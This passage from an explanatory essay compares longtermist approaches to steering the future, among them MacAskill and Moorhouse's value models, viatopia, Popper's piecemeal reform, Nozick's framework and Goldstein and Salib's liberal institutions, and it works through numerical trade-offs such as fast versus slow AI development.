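| Nothing new | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| They remove every risk to survival | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| They remove every shortfall in value | 80% | 100% | 80% |

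Removing all risk to survival adds 2 percentage points, and removing the whole shortfall in value adds 72, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of the future from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be as good as making survival certain.

Preventing dystopias can be a similarly small part of the total. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. If it survives, it has a 20 per cent chance of a dystopia worth nothing and an 80 per cent chance of a decent future worth 12.5 per cent of the best one. Preventing every dystopia would then raise the expected value from 8 to 10 per cent. The other 70 points would have to come from making decent futures much better. A dystopia could also be worse than extinction, and preventing it would then add more because its value would be negative. MacAskill would give suffering about four to ten times as much weight as happiness.

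These results are very sensitive to the two starting numbers. If S is the chance of survival and F the value of the future given survival, the ratio of the two possible gains is S(1 − F) / (F(1 − S)). The first three rows below are MacAskill's, and the rest apply the same formula to more optimistic views of the future:

| Chance of surviving | Value if humanity survives | Gain from perfecting the future, divided by gain from ensuring survival |
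|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 80% | 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 80% | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.44 |

Someone who expects a surviving civilization to get 90 per cent of the way to the best feasible future should care more about survival, because ensuring survival would add 18 points, while perfecting the future would add 8.

MacAskill argues that a world that only just escapes destruction is probably badly coordinated, so the futures people save by preventing a disaster may be worse than average. This strengthens the case for promoting flourishing, but he regards the difficulty of improving the long-term future as the strongest objection to his view. He concludes only that promoting flourishing and preventing disaster are of roughly similar priority.

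### Measuring value with gambles

Value has no natural unit, so the meaning of "10 per cent as good" isn't obvious. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a unit using gambles. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance of anything better.

The value of any other future is the probability p that would make these two prospects equally good:

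- that future, for certain
- a chance p of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise

For example, a woman might think that a free and prosperous world is as good as a gamble with a 95 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction, in which case she values that world at 0.95. Her brother might think it is only as good as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction, in which case he values it at 0.1.

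Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future worth at least 0.5 "mostly great" and one worth at least 0.9 a "eutopia", from the Greek for "good place". They chose "eutopia" because Thomas More's word "utopia" means "no place".

Under this definition, the 10 per cent figure is much more controversial than it first sounds, because it implies that the futures humanity can expect if it survives are, on average, no better than a gamble that would probably kill everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view is not intuitively obvious. They also point out that even if a gamble is better, taking it may be wrong because it risks other people's lives. But some people would refuse the gamble because they think the certain future is nearly as good as any future could be. They would put its value close to 1, which removes most of the 72 points.

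The method also requires that people can compare any two futures. If someone thinks a world of monks is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to a world of artists, they cannot put both on this scale.

### A common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill test their view on an attractive future they call *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that does not harm others, and can join many groups and cultures. Science keeps advancing, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. This future does extremely well on standard of living and liberty, but Moorhouse and MacAskill don't mention social mobility when they describe it.

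They use the name *easygoing liberalism* for the view that abundance and freedom like this are enough for a mostly great future. Their main objection is that a single mistake could cost such a society most of its potential value without any of its members noticing. They give many examples:

- The society might be too small. If more happy lives make the world better, a galaxy full of them could be billions of times more valuable than one solar system.
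- It might have the wrong idea of wellbeing. Today, money and health help people whether wellbeing is pleasure, getting what one wants, or goods such as knowledge and friendship. A civilization that could design new minds might have to choose between filling the world with simple bliss and filling it with lives of effort and understanding.
- It might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs.
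- It might let the first people to reach other star systems keep them, or divide them equally among people who waste them.

It might also mistreat beings whose welfare it does not count. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that there is often no safe choice that every reasonable moral view would approve of, and they do not claim to know the right answer in any of these cases.

The first of these examples depends on the disputed claim that creating additional happy people is good, so someone who thinks morality is about making existing people's lives go well can dismiss it. The second is harder to dismiss, because any society able to design minds would have to decide what is good for them, or let somebody else decide.

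They also suggest a psychological reason why utopia seems close. People tend to think one more success would make their lives nearly perfect, then raise their expectations once they have it. A society might do the same after each improvement. But this doesn't show whether the earlier or the later judgement is mistaken. People in a common-sense utopia might want more because their lives could be far better, or because they had stopped noticing how good their lives were.

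### Why one flaw might spoil everything

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world with five factors at 0.8 each would have a value of 0.8 to the fifth power, or 0.33. If one factor dropped to 0.1 and the other four stayed at 0.8, the value would fall to 0.04. They compare this to a person who has good friends, a good income and a good job but suffers from severe depression. That person's life may be closer to an average one than to the best.

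In one version of the model, a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only 0.03. Three quarters of futures have a value below 0.034, and only one in a thousand exceeds 0.48. Excellent futures are therefore rare even though good scores on individual factors are common.

The model shows how eutopia could be hard to reach, but its numbers depend heavily on how someone sets it up. Multiplying five scores of 0.8 gives about 0.33, while their geometric mean is 0.8. The two methods always rank worlds in the same order, so people could agree on which worlds are better and still disagree about how far short they fall. To defend 0.33, someone has to believe that the world is only as good as a gamble with a one-in-three chance of the best feasible future and a two-in-three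 chance of extinction.

The number of factors is a choice too. If an assessor split each of the five into two and scored every half 0.8, the same world would be worth 0.11. The factors are also unlikely to be independent, because a free press that exposes bad prisons can expose bad hospitals too. If all five always rose and fell together, a future at the 75th percentile would be worth 0.24, compared with 0.034 if they were independent.

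### Views that are hard or easy to satisfy

Whether a free and prosperous society comes close to the best possible future depends a great deal on how value grows with resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view *fussy* if, on that view, few futures come close to the best, and *easygoing* if many do.

On a *linear* view, twice as many equally good lives are twice as valuable. If the best feasible future had a billion times as many people as common-sense utopia, that utopia would achieve about a billionth of the possible value. On a *bounded* view, value approaches a maximum as the population grows. The value of a world with n billion flourishing people might be n / (n + 10), for example. Common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion people, would then achieve about 91% of the maximum, which makes it a eutopia.

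Both views have awkward consequences. On the bounded view, how much value a new community adds depends on how many people already exist elsewhere, perhaps in galaxies it will never contact. The first 10 billion people add 0.5, but another 10 billion add less than 0.01 if 100 billion already exist. The linear view can justify reckless gambles. It ranks a one in 100 million chance of the billionfold future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia, because the gamble has ten times the expected value.

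Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that it is surprisingly difficult to construct a plausible easygoing view, and that most plausible views are fussy. People who would refuse the billionfold gamble can reasonably doubt this, because refusing it means rejecting the simplest fussy view. But even on an easygoing view, avoiding dystopia is not enough to bring about utopia. Common-sense utopia is far above any plausible floor, so a society in which everyone is just above the floors could still be well short of it.

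### Describing the destination

The oldest way to aim for a utopia is to describe one and then try to build it. More's *Utopia* (1516) describes an island where people work six hours a day and the sick get good care in public hospitals, a remarkable standard of living for the time. But citizens need permission to travel, and anyone caught twice without it becomes a slave. More may not have meant the island as a serious proposal, but like the city in Plato's *Republic*, it now looks quite dystopian.

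People defend utopian thinking because a movement needs something to hope for. In *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), Stephen Cave argues that averting an apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of utopia. Cave helps run a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence and wrote the essay for Google DeepMind's new institute. He wants a pragmatic utopianism based on humility and hope, and informed by the turmoil of the twentieth century. He hopes AGI can help establish the conditions for human flourishing, a more modest goal than prescribing how everyone should live.

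*Utopia and the socialist imagination* (McManus, 2026), a review of a book by David Albertson and Jason Blakely, makes a similar case. Karl Marx mocked utopians for writing recipes for the kitchens of the future, but McManus thinks the best of them offer hope without guarantees, a position between blind optimism and the belief that nothing can change. Bostrom says in The Independent that if humanity avoids disaster, it will at some point have to deliberate about where it wants to steer the world.

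Most descriptions of utopia put readers off. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggests that they tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. Stories depend on conflict, and a utopia is supposed to have less of it. A writer can describe only a few ways of life, so everybody seems to live the same way. And readers are attached to the life they know, so large changes feel like losses even when the people living with them would be happy.

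A description of an ideal society can be dull even if life there would not be, just as a factual account of an ordinary happy day would make a dull novel. This makes it harder to win public support for an ideal, because a vague description gives people little to judge, and adding detail gives them more to dislike. Designers who insist on the details anyway may have to force people to live by them.

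### Repairing one problem at a time

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that reformers should fight the greatest and most urgent evils instead of pursuing the greatest ultimate good. He called this *piecemeal social engineering*. People find it easier to agree that a disease or an unjust law should go than to agree on an ideal. If a small reform fails, the damage is limited, and people can see what went wrong and reverse the reform. Rebuilding a whole society changes so much at once that nobody can tell which change caused which result. Popper also thought it would need a strong central government that silenced complaints.

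He accepted that reformers could have an ideal in mind, but he objected to demanding sacrifices now for the sake of a distant blueprint.

The writer Kevin Kelly describes a more optimistic version called *protopia*, a state in which things are slightly better this year than last. These gains compound, so a society that improved by 1 per cent a year would be 2.7 times better off after a century and about 20 times after three. Kelly expects new technology to cause new problems as well, so a protopia never reaches a final state.

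The philosopher SJ Beard also prefers to improve the world one generation at a time. In Existential Hope's *Can you build a great future by just being a good person?*, Beard warns that aiming for a "happy ever after" could be dangerous. Beard wants each generation to ask how to make the next one wiser and more moral. This adds to Popper's approach, because a wiser generation may recognize evils that the present one accepts.

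In his Forethought essay on viatopia, MacAskill argues that solving the most urgent problem first is not enough when many huge problems arrive at once. He compares this approach to climbing by always stepping upwards. The climber may get stuck on top of a low hill, because reaching a higher one would mean walking down first. For example, a government might each year choose the AI policy that raises incomes most that year, and end up with an economy it can't control.

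Popper could answer that a step nobody can reverse isn't piecemeal. This answer is good when people can recognize such a step in advance, but less useful against gradual disempowerment, where no single step looks irreversible.

### Viatopia

MacAskill instead proposes looking for a good intermediate position, which he calls viatopia. He compares humanity to lost travellers who do not know their destination but know they should climb to higher ground, where they can look around. He formally defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome.

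The definition depends more on a society's prospects than on its present comfort. A society with a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 0.9, and otherwise one worth nothing, qualifies because its expected value is 0.54, while a pleasant society certain to have a future worth 0.4 does not. Even a society with a 50 per cent chance of extinction would qualify if it were otherwise sure to reach the best feasible future. Such a society is hardly a safe place to look around from, and counting it conflicts with MacAskill's own wish for very low catastrophic risk. For people who reject numerical values, he offers a second definition, which requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. This definition fits the idea better because it excludes the society with a 50 per cent chance of extinction.

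Besides the primary goods for societies that he lists, MacAskill wants a viatopia to keep many futures possible and to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. These two aims can conflict. For example, a constitution that protects open debate forever prevents later generations from choosing to ban it, although that restriction may be worth accepting.

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, question the threshold itself. In one of their examples, a society has two strategies:

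| Strategy | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small, well-meaning group seizes power and ends democracy | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| The society keeps markets and democracy | 100% | 45% | 45% |

Only the coup offers any chance of a formal viatopia, but the liberal strategy is much better on average. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which one a viatopian should choose.

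A viatopian can reply that the threshold describes a destination and does not tell people to take any risk to reach it. MacAskill also counts the whole history of a society as part of its outcome, so someone who thinks a coup taints everything after it can give the first strategy a much lower value. But if viatopians choose whatever has the highest expected value, the 50 per cent line no longer affects what they do.

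Goldstein and Salib have a similar worry about the *long reflection*, an earlier proposal by Ord and MacAskill for what viatopia might look like. Humanity would first make itself safe and then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what a good future is before doing anything irreversible. Even at 3 per cent annual growth, an economy becomes about 370 times larger in 200 years, which would transform society long before the reflection ended. Preventing this might require bans on space settlement or AI development, which would be hard to reconcile with a free society.

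MacAskill now thinks the reflection could be much shorter, because superintelligent AI could do a lot of thinking quickly. Goldstein and Salib reply that people would still have to decide what to do with the AI's conclusions. If AI could impose them, the result would be illiberal, but if it could only argue for them, people might ignore it.

### A framework for many communities

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick lists people as different as the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, the actress Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asks whether one kind of society could be best for all of them. He thinks not, and proposes a framework in which people form communities with very different rules, such as sharing all property or living by a strict religion. Anyone could leave, and no community could impose its ideal on the others.

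The framework does not depend on anybody knowing the best way to live. People can try a community, see how well it works, and copy or abandon it. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill says the framework could count as a kind of viatopia, and compares it with his own idea of a world in which free choice allows the best societies to win out over time.

Nozick also thought people would be less troubled by low rank if they did not all compare themselves by the same standard. The girl from the twentieth family could move to a town that admires musicians and gain status there without becoming richer.

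As with the Amish, the right to leave is less useful to people with little schooling or few ties elsewhere, and somebody has to decide how much a strict community may hide from its children. The most popular communities may not be the best ones, especially if AI helps them recruit. Some decisions also affect everybody, so if one community builds a dangerous AI system, people in other communities can't escape the risk by moving.

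### Lasting liberal institutions

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, think people should spend less time choosing outcomes and more choosing institutions. They argue that markets under democratic government are the best way to manage even the far future, including one with advanced AI and space settlements. They compare current fears to Marx's. He correctly saw that industry was concentrating wealth but did not foresee how markets, unions of voters and the welfare state would respond.

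One argument for markets is that people often can't say how much they value something until they have to choose between products at different prices, so an AI planner could not simply ask them or look the answer up. Another is that markets can undo an unequal start. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once dominated their industries and no longer do, partly because of competition and, in Standard Oil's case, because the government broke it up.

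Goldstein and Salib favor democracy partly because of the incentives it gives leaders. Suppose a leader has 100 to spend in a town of 100 people, and a water system costing 100 would be worth 3 to each of them. A dictator who needs 5 supporters can keep them loyal by giving each one 20. An elected leader who needs 51 votes could give each supporter only about 2, so the water system is the better way to win. Democracies also correct mistakes, because voters can remove a government when they see things going badly, even if they didn't know the best policy in advance. Goldstein and Salib expect this to matter even more in the far future, when uncertainty will be greater and rulers may live much longer.

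Kulveit and colleagues raise the most serious doubt about this. They fear that a state funded by taxes on AI companies could neglect its citizens, as some oil states do. Goldstein and Salib answer that those states own the oil themselves, whereas a government that taxes privately owned AI still depends on the AI's owners for revenue. If many people owned AI, the government would depend on a large part of the population. If one company owned all the AI, a majority of voters could tax or expropriate it.

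This answer works only while votes still decide who governs and the police and army obey the result. If the company also ran the systems that count votes or guard the parliament, a majority might be unable to enforce its decision. Goldstein and Salib expect institutions to need major changes. For example, they suggest that AI systems built to serve particular people might not be given a vote, because they would only duplicate their owners' votes.

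They also accept that liberalism might achieve only 10 per cent of what is possible, and would still choose it if no other institutions would do better. MacAskill could agree and reply that people should then look for better institutions, because the other 90 per cent is worth some effort. Their liberalism is more ambitious than the easygoing kind, since they strongly favour futures with far more people, and far richer people, than common-sense utopia.

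### Where the three criteria fit

The same three criteria have a different role depending on what people are aiming for:

| Aim | Standard of living | Individual liberty | Social mobility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A described ideal | One feature of the design | One feature, which may give way if people reject the design | As much as the designers want |
| Piecemeal repair | A floor | A floor | A floor, if people suffer from being unable to rise |
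| Viatopia | A means to security and cooperation | A means to better thinking and better choices | A means, if it brings in new leaders and ideas |
| Nozick's framework | For each community to decide | The right to join and leave is the basic rule | For each community to decide, though people can move |
| Liberal institutions | Much of the goal | Much of the goal, and a condition for markets and elections to work | Part of the goal for liberals who value equal opportunity |

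Once everyone was above the floors, a piecemeal reformer would turn to the next problem, which the three criteria might not cover. A viatopian would want to know whether wealth and freedom were making society better at choosing its future. A viatopian could be dissatisfied with a country whose rich and free citizens spent all their time on entertainment, even though many liberals would consider it a success.

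The entry in the liberal row depends on the kind of liberal. For an easygoing liberal, wealth and freedom are most of what makes a future good, and mobility adds fairness. Goldstein and Salib judge institutions by how well they promote social welfare, mostly meaning how far people get what they want. On that view, social mobility would matter to the extent that people want it or open competition helps markets and politics work.

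### Growing more slowly to keep options open

These differences matter when a society has to give up one good thing for another. For example, a government might have to choose between two ways of developing AI. On the fast path, incomes grow by 8 per cent a year, but AI systems soon run the courts, the power grid and the army in ways no later government could undo. On the slow path, every such change stays reversible. Incomes grow by 3 per cent a year for 20 years while people learn to manage the systems, and by 8 per cent after that.

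After 20 years, incomes would be 4.7 times their present level on the fast path and 1.8 times on the slow one. The slow path would then stay about 12 years behind.

Most viatopians would probably choose the slow path. Forethought's list of ways to keep options open includes slowing the *intelligence explosion*, the period when AI might rapidly improve itself, and delaying decisions about who gets the resources of space. If the future lasts 10,000 years and each year counts equally, 12 lost years are about 0.1 per cent of it. Raising the chance of a near-best future by one percentage point would be worth more than those years. The slow path could still be the worse choice if a less careful country used the 20 years to take the lead, or if the delay prolonged some other risk of extinction.

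A piecemeal reformer would look first at people who are suffering now. If half a million people in the country died each year and the fast path's medicine could have saved a tenth of them, a 12-year delay in getting it would lead to about 600,000 preventable deaths. Popper thought it wrong to sacrifice one generation for the supposed good of later ones. But he also wanted reforms to be reversible, so he would have had reason to reject the fast path's treatment of the courts and the army. He might have looked for a way to speed up medicine alone.

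Someone with a detailed utopia in mind may see little value in keeping options open, because every option lets people leave the plan. If the plan requires great wealth, as Amodei's hopes for poor countries do, the fast path looks better. Post-growth writers, whose ideal society has enough of everything and no need for more, might reject both paths. In Nozick's framework, each community could choose its own speed, as long as the fast ones could not endanger the others.

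Goldstein and Salib would be suspicious of a policy that held back growth for 20 years, since growth is one of the main things they value in markets. They would also object strongly to the fast path, because voters could no longer correct a mistake. They might accept limits that an elected parliament could repeal, especially on AI in courts and armies, and let companies expand quickly elsewhere.

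A vote on the two paths would still exclude everyone born later, who would have to live with any irreversible results. An 80-year-old with heart disease could die during a 12-year wait, and would have little selfish reason to care what the army was like in a century. Goldstein and Salib expect people to have more selfish reason to care about the distant future if they come to live for thousands of years, because they would live in it themselves.
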